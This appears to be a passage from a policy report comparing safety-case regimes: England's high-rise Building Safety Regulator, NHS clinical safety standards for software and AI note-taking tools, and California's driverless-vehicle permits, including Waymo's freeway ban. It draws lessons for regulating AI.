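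Results by type of landlord complicate both readings. In the freedom of information figures, BSR refused 81% of applications from resident management companies and 84% from right-to-manage companies, which leaseholders also run. Lack of experience would explain these rates well, but BSR also refused 80% of applications from councils, which have paid housing staff. It refused only about half of those from registered providers of social housing (mostly housing associations). Brocade suggests that the age and complexity of the buildings, and the order in which BSR called them in, may matter more than who wrote the report. The rate for right-to-manage companies is based on only 37 decisions, so it could change considerably.

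Nobody can settle the question from BSR's records. Each landlord gets a letter explaining what was wrong with its own application, but BSR does not keep the reasons for refusal in a form that anyone can count across the 658. It would be particularly useful to know what landlords that applied again had to change before they passed. If they only had to rewrite the report, the first refusal was mainly about the writing, whereas repairs to fire doors or a strengthened wall would show that BSR had found a real danger.

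Most likely, both happened, and the second made the first harder to see. If a regulator refuses well-run buildings with badly written reports in the same way as badly run buildings, its inspectors have less time for the badly run ones. The missing structural assessments justify requiring landlords to do this work, but not calling in more than 1,400 landlords before publishing clear criteria.

### Too few people to review the work

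BSR needed structural engineers, fire specialists and building inspectors, but the industry it regulates was recruiting from the same small pool. BSR had planned to borrow many of them from councils, fire services and private firms. It told the committee that trouble assembling teams of these specialists had delayed its work on both certificates and building projects. It also doubted that higher pay would solve the problem, since it would mostly move specialists between organisations.

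The best data on capacity come from a separate process called Gateway 2, in which BSR must approve building work on a high-rise before it starts. BSR checks whether the proposed design complies with building regulations, so Gateway 2 approval rates cannot be compared with those for certificates. BSR was supposed to decide within 8 weeks for work on an existing building and 12 weeks for a new one, but it needed five or six weeks just to convene a team. It had expected outside experts to do more than three-quarters of the work, but its own staff did most of it. It also received about five times as many applications as expected for one category of work on existing buildings, according to the legal news site Mondaq. Relatively minor jobs had fallen into the category by accident.

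Applicants were unprepared too. BSR rejected 40% of Gateway 2 applications at the first check, often because they lacked basic information that the law requires.

In August 2025 the Building Safety Regulator (BSR) set up a unit with its own inspectors and engineers, initially for new buildings. BSR's *Building control approval application data* (2026) gives an overall approval rate of 67% for the 12 weeks to 29 March 2026. The rate rose to 77% for the 12 weeks to 28 June and to 92% (370 of 403 applications) for the 12 weeks to 1 November.

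More staff probably helped, as BSR's internal teams for this work grew by 25 people in the three months to June (Building Safety Regulator, 2026). The effect of guidance is harder to judge. BSR published new guidance on the detail it expects, and on common shortfalls, on 22 June, six days before the end of the period in which the rate was 77%. It may have had little effect even on the autumn figures, because approvals were typically taking 20 to 32 weeks, so most of the successful applicants had probably applied before it came out. Earlier guidance, including a set that an industry body published in July 2025, had more time to take effect. BSR does find that well-prepared applications move about 50% faster, but applicants who prepare well may also be better in other ways.

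The approval rates also leave out applications that never reached a decision. Between April and June 2026, BSR decided 237 applications for internal work on existing high-rises, while another 299 were invalid or withdrawn. It approved 73% of the applications it decided, but only about a third of the combined total. A regulator can raise its approval rate by rejecting more applications as invalid before deciding them, so anyone judging a new assurance scheme should ask for both figures.

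Since July 2026, BSR has called in new buildings for certificate assessment only when necessary, while it works through existing applications and revises the process. Volunteer-run companies will get more time to prepare their evidence, and BSR is considering a faster second assessment for landlords it has refused, according to Inside Housing's *BSR changing approach to building assessment certificates after two-thirds refused*. The legal duties have not changed, so a landlord must still have a safety case report, even if nobody is likely to read it for years.

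### What carries over to AI

A regulator that wants safety cases for AI will face the same shortage of reviewers, and it will probably be worse, because few people understand both machine learning and safety arguments, and software companies pay them well. The regulator should find out how many cases its staff can read in a year before it decides how many organisations must submit one. It should also start with a small group, publish a few of the successful cases with private details removed, and only then extend the duty to everyone else. Recording the reasons for each refusal under a fixed set of headings would take little effort and would show later applicants where others had failed.

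BSR also regrets having to work building by building. If it finds that a landlord's staff lack the right skills, it can require the landlord to fix the failure in that building, but not to train its staff in its other buildings. The same problem would arise with a hospital group or a bank that used 40 AI systems and had one weak team checking them all. BSR now intends to concentrate first on organisations responsible for several high-rises.

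The timetable does not suit AI. A tower block changes slowly enough that a careful assessment stays mostly relevant for a year or two, although even then Cascade Risk doubts that a report written only for the certificate will stay accurate as the building changes. If a supplier updates its model every month, a 20-week review would end with a decision about a version that is four updates old. For software, the safety case has to state in advance which changes the deployer may make freely, which need new tests and which need a new approval. The law already requires something similar of builders, who must assess the consequences of every change they make to an approved design.

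Landlords also have an easier subject, because they deal with two kinds of danger that engineers have studied for generations, whereas the deployer of a chatbot may not know all the dangers. But two towers of the same design can differ in their cladding, repairs and residents, so each needs its own assessment. Copies of a piece of software are identical, so a supplier could write one part of the argument for all its customers, leaving each to add what is particular to its own use.

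A regulator can also enforce a refusal more easily for software than for housing. BSR could hardly have emptied the 658 buildings whose landlords it refused, since the residents had nowhere else to live. A benefits office or an ambulance service that loses permission to use an AI system can return to its old procedure the same day, if it has kept the procedure and enough staff who remember how to follow it.

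## NHS software: mandatory safety cases without routine enforcement

Software that drafts a doctor's notes or sorts referral letters can affect a patient's care without counting as a medical device. In England, the supplier and every organisation that deploys it must still each produce a safety case. The National Health Service (NHS) has required this through standards since 2009, much longer than high-rise landlords have had theirs. But the Building Safety Regulator reads landlords' reports and refuses many of them, while no national body routinely checks whether NHS safety cases exist.

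The standards grew out of a large programme to computerise the health service. According to Sujan and colleagues, the National Patient Safety Agency reported in 2004 that the programme had no formal risk assessments and no system for managing clinical safety. Officials then borrowed from engineering standards, including the Ministry of Defence's.

### From the supplier to the surgery

The supplier's standard is DCB0129 and the deployer's is DCB0160, both named after the Data Coordination Board, which published them. An AI note-taking tool illustrates how they work together. These tools, which the NHS calls ambient scribes or ambient voice technology, listen to a consultation and draft the entry for the patient's record. In an invented example, a patient tells her GP that she stopped taking warfarin, a blood thinner, in March, but the draft lists it among her current medicines.

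Long before that consultation, the supplier must appoint a clinical safety officer (CSO), a registered health professional with training in digital safety. The CSO looks for hazards and records them in a hazard log. One entry might be "note lists a medicine that the patient no longer takes". It would give the causes (the tool misses a word, or its language model fills a gap with something plausible), the possible harm (another doctor withholds a treatment that would be dangerous with warfarin), the controls and the remaining risk. The supplier then writes a clinical safety case report to summarise this work and argue that the product is safe enough to use.

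If the main control is that the GP reads and corrects the draft before saving it, the surgery has to enforce it, because the supplier can't. According to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*, any health organisation considering a product can ask for the supplier's DCB0129 documents and should get them. The surgery's clinical safety officer then writes a separate safety case under DCB0160, covering the hazards the supplier has passed on and local ones such as a noisy room. Each deployer has to write its own case, although a supplier can reuse the same one for every customer.

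The second case is necessary because the supplier can test how often drafts contain dangerous errors, but only the surgery can find out how carefully its GPs read them. Suppose 1 draft in 200 contains a dangerous error and a surgery produces 200 notes a day. If the GPs catch nine errors in ten, the surgery will save a note with a dangerous error about once every ten days. If they are running late and catch only half, it will happen about every two days.

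Both standards continue to apply after launch. The supplier has to revisit its safety case when it changes the product or hears of an incident, and the deployer has to consider the risks of updating and retiring the product. The standards require a list of hazards, a written argument and monitoring, but their provisions for independent assessment and approval are weak. The CSO usually works for the organisation whose product or plans are under review, and no outside body has to approve the tool before it goes live.

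### Current guidance for AI note-taking tools

*The NHS's digital blind spot* (Grimes and Oskrochi, 2025) says a letter from NHS England about AI scribing tools revealed that many clinicians did not know about these duties when the tools arrived. NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* now states that a deployer must complete the DCB0160 documents, including a safety case, a hazard log and a monitoring framework.

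The guidance reached its third version on 29 July 2026, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Ambient scribing in the NHS*. On the same day, NHS England and the medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), published a letter about which tools count as devices. Burges Salmon, another law firm, explained in *AI-enabled ambient scribing in healthcare* that under the earlier guidance, a tool that produced a summary was a device if health professionals used the summary for any medical purpose. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026) confirms that tools intended to support diagnosis, treatment or automated clinical actions are devices. A tool that only documents the consultation can stay outside the device rules, according to a summary by the consultancy 8fold Governance, *MHRA Ambient Voice Technology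 Guidance 2026*.

The tool that recorded the warfarin incorrectly might be one of these. It only records information and makes no recommendations, but the next doctor will rely on what it wrote. The two safety cases are now the main check on the clinical safety of such tools.

NHS England also runs a public list, the *Ambient Voice Technology Self-Certified Supplier Registry*, which had 30 suppliers in July 2026. Suppliers must complete a national assessment form that includes DCB0129, but NHS England makes only "preliminary completion checks" and does not endorse any of them. The local organisation remains responsible for assurance. A practice manager could easily mistake a place on the list for approval.

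Like the first landlords, deployers also have few examples to follow. NHS England's *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings* promises example hazard logs and other templates during 2026 and 2027, but many organisations will have started using the tools by then.

### What NHS organisations reported

Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues published the first national count of safety cases in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards* (*Journal of Medical Internet Research*, October 2025). They sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organisations in England: 187 trusts that run hospitals, mental health or community services, 10 ambulance trusts, and 42 integrated care boards (ICBs), which plan and pay for local care.

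By June 2025, 204 organisations had replied, and 178 of them gave usable figures, covering 14,747 deployments. A deployment is one product in use at one organisation, so a product that 50 trusts use counts 50 times. The median organisation had both safety cases for 25.6% of its deployments. Thirteen organisations reported both for everything they used, and 16 reported none.

| Safety cases on record | Deployments | Out of | Share |
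|---|---|---|---|
| Both supplier's and deployer's | 1,612 | 9,292 | 17.3% |
| Supplier's only | 746 | 8,560 | 8.7% |
| Deployer's only | 415 | 9,014 | 4.6% |
| Neither | 5,982 | 8,536 | 70.1% |

The totals differ, and the shares add up to slightly more than 100%, because not every organisation answered every question. The 17.3% in the first row is about half the average organisation's rate of 34.7%, so organisations with more software tended to have safety cases for a smaller share of it.

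The study's headline figure of more than 10,000 deployments without any documented assurance is an extrapolation. The organisations reported 5,982 such deployments. Oskrochi and colleagues assumed that the rest of the 14,747 were similar and arrived at 10,470, although a rate of 70.1% gives about 10,340. The assumption seems reasonable and may even understate the total, because an organisation that can't say whether it has safety cases probably doesn't have many.

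The percentages make the counts look more reliable than they are. Organisations reported on themselves and did not agree on what to count. Trusts gave totals from 3 to 1,115, and one organisation said that only its "five core" patient record systems qualified. The standards also cover some clerical software, and the study's counts do not separate purchasing systems from those that calculate drug doses. The study left out GP surgeries and social care, where the standards also apply, so its results cannot show how the surgery in the warfarin example would compare.

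No one read the safety cases for the study, either. Some may be templates with the name changed, or copies of another hospital's. Oskrochi and colleagues have seen both, so the share of deployments with a good safety case is probably below 17.3%. At least two of the study's four authors sell clinical safety services and would gain from stricter enforcement, so their recommendations should be treated with care, but the figures came from the NHS organisations.

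### Why so few deployments have both

In August 2026 the same researchers published a second analysis, in *BMJ Innovations*, of the comments that organisations had sent with their figures, along with previously unpublished data on CSOs' working hours. A BMJ Group press release gives slightly different totals for the original survey, 14,848 deployments and 211 replies, without explaining the change. Seven late replies covering 101 deployments would account for it, but that is a guess. The main percentages are the same to the nearest whole number.

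The second analysis identifies four causes that make one another worse: poor understanding of the standards, weak governance, ineffective assurance processes, and treating the CSO role as an extra duty for someone who already has another job. Trusts had an average of 1.3 full-time-equivalent CSOs, and the first study found an average of 107 deployments per trust, or about 82 per full-time CSO. With 220 working days in a year, each deployment would get less than three days a year, including work on any new safety cases. Even this is optimistic, because the comments suggested that the reported hours were too high. At 11 organisations, the CSO was a senior leader, such as the chief nurse, who had little time for the role.

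Integrated care boards had only 0.4 of a full-time clinical safety officer on average. In its guidance on note-taking tools, NHS England nevertheless tells organisations that lack the means to comply with the standards to ask their local board for help.

The comments also show that when the duty is split, each side can wait for the other. One organisation did not ask for DCB0129 documents when buying software, because suppliers "should provide this by default", and did not record whether they had. Another had asked, received nothing, and put off assessing the systems until their next upgrade. Across the study, 74.7% of deployments had no supplier's safety case on record. Without one, a hospital has to guess how the software might fail, and a supplier that can sell its product anyway has little reason to write one. Some NHS buyers do insist on seeing the documents. NHS England's *Clinical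 Safety* requirements, which apply to one purchasing route, make suppliers submit their plan, report and hazard log for a full assessment.

Oskrochi and colleagues criticise organisations that misjudged what the standards cover, because they consider the definitions clear. But they also report that later national guidance narrowed the scope. The standards apply to software that provides information for health and social care, while the guidance limited this to tools used in "real-time or near-real-time" direct care, a condition that the standards themselves do not contain. A hospital that followed the guidance could have left out much of its software in good faith.

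### Missing documents and unsafe software

A tool without a safety case can still be safe. In October 2024, the Digital Health CSO Council, a network of clinical safety officers, argued that old systems that had run for years without trouble probably carried less risk. Its chair, Ben Jeeves, still called the study's findings "alarming but not surprising", according to Digital Health News' *More than 70% of NHS DHTs have no clinical safety assurance*.

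Oskrochi and colleagues reply with four examples of faults that people took years to find or fix:

- The national breast screening system had incompatible parts and a fail-safe that did not work. The fault lasted from 2009 to 2018 and affected 122,000 women.
- A GP records system fed wrongly coded data into QRISK2, which estimates a patient's risk of heart attack or stroke. This lasted from 2009 to 2016 and affected at least 260,000 people.
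- A records system from the company Cerner sent referrals and prescriptions to the wrong place, with 149 recorded cases of harm.
- Horizon, the Post Office's accounting system, produced false shortfalls, and courts convicted more than 700 subpostmasters.

Horizon has nothing to do with patient care, and "affected" does not mean injured, but the other examples do undermine the CSO Council's argument. A wrong QRISK2 score looks like any other score, so a GP would have seen nothing unusual, and years without complaints were almost no evidence that the software was right. Staff also under-report software problems. The Nimrod's 30 years without a fire misled people in much the same way.

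But the examples do not show that safety cases would have prevented the harm. The breast screening and QRISK2 faults both began in 2009, the year the NHS introduced its standards, and lasted at least seven years. Either nobody wrote safety cases for these systems or the safety cases missed the faults, and the study does not report which. The trade magazine National Health Executive reports that safety investigators found hospital prescribing systems varied so widely that the variation could cause new prescribing errors, and that compliance with the digital safety standards was inconsistent. There seems to be no count of patients harmed for lack of a safety case.

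A fairly small study could settle much of this. Researchers could pick 50 deployments at random from those without any documents, write the missing safety cases, and record how many revealed a hazard that needed a change to the software or the way staff used it. If only two or three did, that would support the CSO Council's view of old systems. Its argument would still not apply to AI note-taking tools, because they have no long record and their suppliers change them often.

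### The 2026 review

NHS England has been reviewing both standards since December 2024. It held 11 focus groups in 2025, and a public consultation ran from 29 June to 11 September 2026. The 2018 versions were still current in September 2026.

The 2018 versions of the standards are less binding than the word "mandatory" suggests. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that health bodies only have to "have regard to" them, which in English law usually means that a body must consider a standard but may depart from it for a good reason. Parliament has since strengthened the underlying law, replacing "have regard to" with "must comply" from July 2025 and allowing the duty to cover IT suppliers from February 2026. The stronger wording does not apply to the 2018 versions, but NHS England expects future revisions to use it.

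It is less clear that anyone will check whether the standards are followed. All the focus groups wanted them to remain compulsory, but consistently found the current ways of securing compliance insufficient. They asked for clearer consequences and for links with regulators' inspections. NHS England asks about compliance and oversight near the end of its 41 questions, in a part on guidance and support that also contains the questions specifically about AI and old systems. It says that changes to the standards themselves will probably come from an earlier part. One option for old systems is to let organisations justify them retrospectively as "proven in use". After QRISK2, this justification should require evidence that someone would have noticed a fault.

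### What healthcare lacked in 2016

Sujan and colleagues doubted in 2016 that healthcare was ready to use safety cases as other industries do. They thought it first needed regulators with compatible approaches, an agreed level of acceptable risk, training for both inspectors and hospitals, and evidence that safety cases were worth the cost. Without these, they feared, hospitals would treat the safety case as one more document for the regulator. They preferred to start with safety cases that set out risks honestly, and thought hospitals would need a promise that this honesty would not count against them.

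Training has made the most progress. Thousands of people have trained as CSOs, but the course typically takes only 9 to 12 hours, much of it online. Oversight seems to have gone backwards. In 2016 an NHS agency required suppliers and hospitals to submit their safety cases and had hired safety engineers from other industries to help set this up. Oskrochi and colleagues found that by 2025 no central system tracked who had complied. None of the consultation's questions is about how much risk is acceptable. NHS England credits the standards with helping to identify and reduce clinical risks, but gives no figures.

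The survey suggests that the promise about honesty has not been met either. Thirty-six organisations at first claimed exemptions from answering some or all of the questions, and the researchers withheld individual organisations' results from the published data because publishing them could damage reputations. A hospital that admits to 300 systems without safety cases may look worse than one that never counted, so tougher enforcement on its own could encourage hospitals to count fewer systems.

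The national survey recommends that the Care Quality Commission, which inspects health and care providers, enforce the standards. The Commission could not read every safety case, because 14,747 of them would take about 19 years at the pace of the Building Safety Regulator's certificate decisions. But many of these deployments use the same products, so a national team could read each supplier's case once and publish the result, much like the public database of suppliers' reports that the survey proposes. Hospitals would then know which hazards they had inherited, and inspectors could concentrate on the deployers' half of the safety case. For a note-taking tool, that would mean visiting to find out whether the doctors read the drafts before saving them.

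## Driverless vehicles in California: a safety case as a condition of the permit

A company needs a state permit to run driverless taxis in California, and since April 2026 its application must describe a safety case. The NHS has required safety cases for much longer but, unlike California, does not require an outside body to approve them before deployment. California can also impose restrictions after granting a permit, as it did in November 2026 when it barred Waymo, the leading American robotaxi company, from its freeways.

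### Self-certification and its limits

Car makers in the United States certify that their own vehicles meet standards set by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). These standards, set under a 1966 law, cover equipment such as brakes, lights and airbags. NHTSA doesn't approve a model before it goes on sale, but it tests some cars afterwards, investigates defects and can order recalls. In Europe, a maker needs official approval for each new type of car before selling it.

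Self-certification suits equipment that a laboratory can test, but it does not cover driving ability, which states assess by examining and licensing human drivers. A driverless car has no human driver to examine, and it could meet every federal brake standard and still not recognise a closed road.

California deals with this gap through permits, under a 2012 state law. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced the current rules on 28 April in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The DMV now requires a company to test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to deploy its vehicles commercially. Each testing stage requires at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy autonomous vehicles, which the state previously barred from its roads. According to Sidley's *California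 Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), vehicles that travel at no more than about 25 miles per hour need only 10,000 miles per stage. Robotaxi companies must also satisfy the state's Public Utilities Commission, whose separate requirements did not change, according to Covington's *California's new AV rules open door to heavy-duty deployment* (2026).

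### What a company must file

California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines a safety case much as British engineers do. The company has to argue that its driving system poses no "unreasonable risk" of an accident, injury or death. The evidence must cover five areas:

- **Functional safety:** what happens when a part breaks.
- **Safety of the intended function:** harm that occurs with every part working, for example when the software takes a flooded road for a wet one.
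- **AI safety:** risks particular to machine learning.
- **Cybersecurity:** protection against attacks on the car or its communications.
- **Operational safety:** how the company runs its fleet from day to day.

The regulation adds 14 "core safety information elements", including the intended use, operating conditions, tests, maintenance, misuse by passengers and the procedure after a crash. A company that leaves one out must explain why it doesn't apply. Some details are compulsory, such as the average and maximum delay on the link between a car and the remote staff who help it. But a list of likely hazards is only something that the description of the intended use "may include". Any serious applicant will presumably provide one, and the DMV can ask for it. Making it optional is still odd, since a safety case depends on it.

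The company files a "comprehensive description" of the safety case, without all the evidence. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that the evidence may be "highly technical and voluminous". That is true, and few officials would want to receive all of it, but the company chooses what the description includes. In the bath example, a summary could accurately mention six months of temperature readings and omit the three weeks when nobody took any. A reviewer should at least pick a few claims and ask for all the evidence behind them.

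The DMV may bring in outside experts, bound by confidentiality, to review the safety case, but it doesn't have to, so the technical depth of the review will vary. The DMV still decides independently of the company. It has far fewer applicants than England's high-rise regulator, so it can more realistically read each case closely.

The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires the DMV to approve a complete application if the company's testing satisfies the department that the system poses no unreasonable risk. A deployment permit has no expiry date, whereas a testing permit lasts two years.

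### UL 4600 and the Waymo audit

The DMV chose not to prescribe a standard, because it found that no single standard covers driverless systems. Its list of core elements follows the work of an industry group, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium. The best-known standard written for such systems is UL 4600, which the American standards organisation UL first published in 2020. Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, led the drafting.

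UL 4600 covers products that operate without a person supervising them. It requires the maker to write a safety case and gives long lists of things that people tend to forget, such as unusual road users or a sensor that slowly gets dirty. The maker must address the relevant items or justify leaving them out. UL 4600 also calls for independent assessment. It sets no pass mark for how safe a car must be and doesn't prescribe a road test.

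Its most useful idea for AI is the safety performance indicator, a measurement the maker uses to detect when a claim in the safety case has stopped being true. If a safety case claims that a car will stop before it enters deep water, the indicator would be the number of times cars in the fleet have driven into deep water. After even one such entry, the engineers should re-examine the argument. The indicator is a practical form of the fifth element, monitoring that updates the argument.

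In November 2025 Waymo announced that TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company, had audited its safety case programme. Such an audit examines how a company writes, reviews and maintains its safety cases. It is useful, particularly in an industry used to certifying itself, but it does not test the cars or approve a particular version of the software, and it does not cover any version Waymo has released since. These limits matter because Waymo began running robotaxis on California's freeways in the same month as the announcement, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026), and its worst regulatory trouble has come from freeway driving.

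### What 50,000 miles can prove

NHTSA estimates that human drivers in the United States had about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles in 2024. If a company completes 50,000 test miles without a fatal crash, the formula for clean trials gives a 95% upper bound of 3/50,000 per mile, or about 6,000 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. The test therefore could not rule out that the car is 5,000 times as deadly as a human driver.

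| Requirement | Test miles | Upper bound with no fatal crash, per 100 million miles | Multiple of the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light vehicle, change to an existing permit | 25,000 | 12,000 | 10,000 |
| Light vehicle, each stage | 50,000 | 6,000 | 5,000 |
| Heavy vehicle, change to an existing permit | 250,000 | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| Heavy vehicle, each stage | 500,000 | 600 | 500 |
| Mileage needed to match human drivers | 250 million | 1.2 | 1 |

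The last column is rough because it compares fatal crashes with deaths and uses one human rate for every kind of vehicle, but no refinement would close a gap that large. A fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving 150 miles a day, would need about four and a half years to cover 250 million miles, and the count might have to start again after any software update during that time.

A safe car could also easily fail this test. A robotaxi fleet with half the human death rate would average 1.5 deaths in 250 million miles, and its chance of having none would be e^(−1.5), or about 22%. A regulator that required no deaths over that distance would therefore turn away nearly four out of five companies whose cars were twice as safe as human drivers.

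Less severe crashes happen more often, so measuring their rate takes fewer miles, but still more than California requires. If human drivers have four crashes with injuries per million miles, a company would need to drive 750,000 miles without one to show that its cars were no worse. The miles in the first stage are also weak evidence of how the car behaves alone, because a safety driver is there to prevent crashes.

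The requirement has some value as a check on whether a company is ready to be taken seriously. A car that needs human help every ten miles would struggle to complete 50,000 miles, and driving that far will expose many ordinary faults.

### What can support the claim instead

A company can test rare situations without waiting for them to occur. It might build a mock road closure on a private track and then vary the cones, lighting and traffic in thousands of simulations. California asks companies to test under controlled conditions before going on public roads, and it suggests that they explain how their testing covers dangers they haven't thought of. The safety case also has to give reasons for trusting the simulator, since simulated water, for example, may reflect light differently from real water.

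Minor events can also give early warning. Companies must report hard braking, system failures and cars immobilized in traffic to the DMV. These events happen often enough to measure, but someone has to show that a car with fewer of them will also have fewer fatal crashes.

The California DMV used to collect reports of "disengagements" during testing, meaning every time the car left autonomous mode. The industry opposed expanding those reports, and the DMV agreed that they included too many routine and precautionary interventions to be informative. The new reports cover only takeovers after a malfunction that stops the system from driving reliably. This measure is cleaner but leaves more to the company's judgement. If a car heads for a closed lane with every sensor working, it isn't obvious that the safety driver's intervention counts.

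Once a large fleet is in service, its crash record becomes the best evidence. Kristofer Kusano and colleagues at Waymo, writing in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human benchmarks for the same cities. They found 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or worse, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. A separate study by researchers from Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re found that, over 25.3 million miles, Waymo's cars had 88% fewer liability claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than human drivers. Differences this large would be hard to explain by a slightly unfair benchmark.

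Both studies have limits. Waymo's own staff took part in them. There were few serious crashes, so the 85% figure is much less precise than the figures for minor ones. The mileage is also too low to compare death rates reliably, because human drivers at the national rate would have fewer than one death in 56.7 million miles. Most importantly for California, those miles were on ordinary streets, so they do not support a claim about freeways, where the speeds and hazards are different.

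Waymo claims 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers, according to Potter (2026) in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026), in the Los Angeles Times, cites the newspaper's own analysis of federal data, which found that Waymo's crash rate per mile is falling. Waymo's accidents in Los Angeles tripled last year, but the company also put more cars on the road. *California to Waymo* (2026), in the truckers' magazine Land Line, reports that Waymo accounted for 536 of the 572 autonomous vehicle crashes California had recorded by 19 November. Little can be inferred from this count, because a company with most of the cars will have most of the crashes.

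### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo drove into floodwater in San Antonio, Texas, and the current swept it into a creek. According to SFist's *Glitch Allows Waymos to Enter Flooded Roads, Prompting Probe, Voluntary Recall* (2026), Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles because the software slowed them for roads that might be flooded but did not necessarily stop them. SFist suspects that Waymo had overcorrected, since earlier versions sometimes stopped in traffic for small puddles. Even if that guess is wrong, making the car more cautious about water makes it more likely to block a road, so a safety case has to address both hazards together.

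On 12 May Waymo said it had added restrictions to keep its cars away from roads where flash floods might occur. Eight days later, one of its cars drove a journalist through flooded streets in Atlanta several times and left her stranded. AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026) reports that the company then paused service in Atlanta, Nashville and four cities in Texas.

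These cities are outside California's authority, but the recall also covered cars in California. The state requires a company to name the conditions its cars can't handle, including bad weather, and to describe how the car will recognise them. The company must also certify that its cars cannot drive themselves outside their stated operating conditions. This is easy to guarantee for a city boundary, because the car can track its location, but for a flood it depends on the car's ability to tell deep water from a wet road, which failed in San Antonio.

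Waymo could instead stop all its cars whenever heavy rain is forecast, and it does something like this. The company had tracked the storm that reached the Bay Area on 18 November and reduced its fleet, then paused service at about 11 a.m. Even so, one car blocked a flooded junction in San Francisco and another broke down elsewhere in the city, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). Stopping earlier would have avoided this, but would mean more days without service. A safety case should state that choice openly and give the amount of rain at which Waymo withdraws its cars.

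A power cut in San Francisco in December 2025 exposed a different assumption, that cars get into difficulty independently. Waymo's cars can send remote staff a request to confirm what to do at a junction with dead traffic lights. During the blackout they all sent requests at once, which overwhelmed the staff and left the cars stalled in traffic. If 1 car in 50 normally needs help at any moment, 20 people can look after a fleet of 1,000, but not when a blackout causes cars across the city to need help at the same time.

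### Updating the safety case

California originally proposed that companies file a revised safety case within ten business days of any material change to its core elements. Companies said the meaning of "material" was unclear and that filing every change would be burdensome. The DMV dropped the requirement. A company now describes its safety case when it applies for a permit or for certain changes to one, or when the DMV asks.

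The changes that need approval include a new type of road, a new area, a different vehicle model and an increase in top speed of more than 15 miles per hour. A software update isn't on the list, so a company can change how its cars respond to water without sending the DMV a new safety argument, even though the old one may no longer be correct.

Companies have a point that safety fixes shouldn't have to wait weeks for approval, but the DMV could let them install a fix immediately and send the revised argument afterwards. It could also define "material" narrowly, for instance as any change that follows a recall. Companies already have to send the DMV a copy of every federal defect report on the day they file it, so they could attach the revised pages.

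The DMV also gave way on several smaller points. It dropped plans to require permits for remote assistants, to make trucking companies list every route, and to have companies explain the cause of each hard-braking event. Most of the objections to these plans were reasonable individually, but together the concessions leave the DMV more dependent on asking questions after something has gone wrong. Todd Spencer, who leads an association of truck drivers whose members may lose work to driverless trucks, accuses the industry of fighting "tooth and nail against even minimal transparency and accountability". ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026) reports that the truck developer Aurora welcomed the new rules and that Waymo said it appreciated the chance to help inform them.

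The industry's broader complaint is that rules differ between states, and it has long wanted a single federal framework. This should be less of a problem with safety cases than with prescriptive rules, because a company can use most of the same argument in every state and add a section on local conditions, such as floods in Texas or freeways in California.

### The freeway ban

Waymo had trouble with freeway construction zones for months before the ban. In May it paused its freeway rides, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars because their software had failed to recognise closures in Arizona and California. According to Potter, the recall report lists more than a dozen incursions. The cars returned to the freeways in July.

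On 5 November three Waymo vehicles entered an active construction zone on Route 101, south of San Francisco. The next day another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. The DMV restricted Waymo's permit on 11 November. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that, according to the DMV, the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had made corrections.

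The DMV called the freeway service an "imminent hazard", which in the regulations means a substantial likelihood of severe injury if the state waits for a full investigation. This let it act at once instead of giving the 30 days' notice otherwise required before restricting a deployment permit. The DMV can limit the size of a fleet, restrict the hours or weather in which it operates, or require a person in the car. These options make it easier to act early, because officials don't have to choose between closing a whole business and doing nothing. Waymo continued its service on ordinary streets. It also stopped freeway rides in other states, which California could not have ordered.

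The ban shows that the power to restrict a permit can matter more than the documents submitted to get it. NHTSA already knew about the problem in construction zones from the June recall, but the cars were back on the freeways a month later. The ban doesn't show whether a review of the safety case under the new rules would have found the problem, because Waymo's freeway service began five months before those rules.

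Waymo replied that the incidents on Route 101 caused no collisions or injuries, and the company usually defends itself by citing its crash record. Koopman has argued for years that a good average isn't enough. In his view, a company must also avoid driving that would count as negligent in a person, and must not shift risk onto vulnerable people or leave known defects in place. The construction zones fit his argument because a robotaxi could prevent hundreds of ordinary collisions and still endanger road workers, who would bear the risk without getting the benefit. Since the DMV can restrict freeways alone, lives saved elsewhere are a poor reason to leave the workers at risk, though they are a strong reason to keep the service running on streets where it does well.

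Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that the ban will last until Waymo demonstrates effective corrections. The DMV hasn't published a numerical threshold for "effective", and one would be useful. Suppose Waymo's cars pass 200 freeway closures a night. To show with 95% confidence that they wrongly enter fewer than 1 in 1,000, the company would need about 3,000 closures without a mistake. At a rate of 1 in 1,000, a car could still drive in among the workers about once every five nights. Showing a rate below 1 in 100,000 with the same confidence would take about 300,000 closures without a mistake, or about four years of driving.

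A guard, like the cut-off on the bath, might therefore be more convincing than a long record without failures. California's rules already include a similar guard for emergencies. Officials can send a robotaxi company a message marking an area its cars must avoid, and the company has two minutes to direct them away. If road crews could do the same for planned closures, the cars would have a second source of information that did not depend on recognising cones in the dark. The safety case would then have to show that crews send the messages on time and that the cars obey them.

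## Banks: model validation and the exclusion of generative AI

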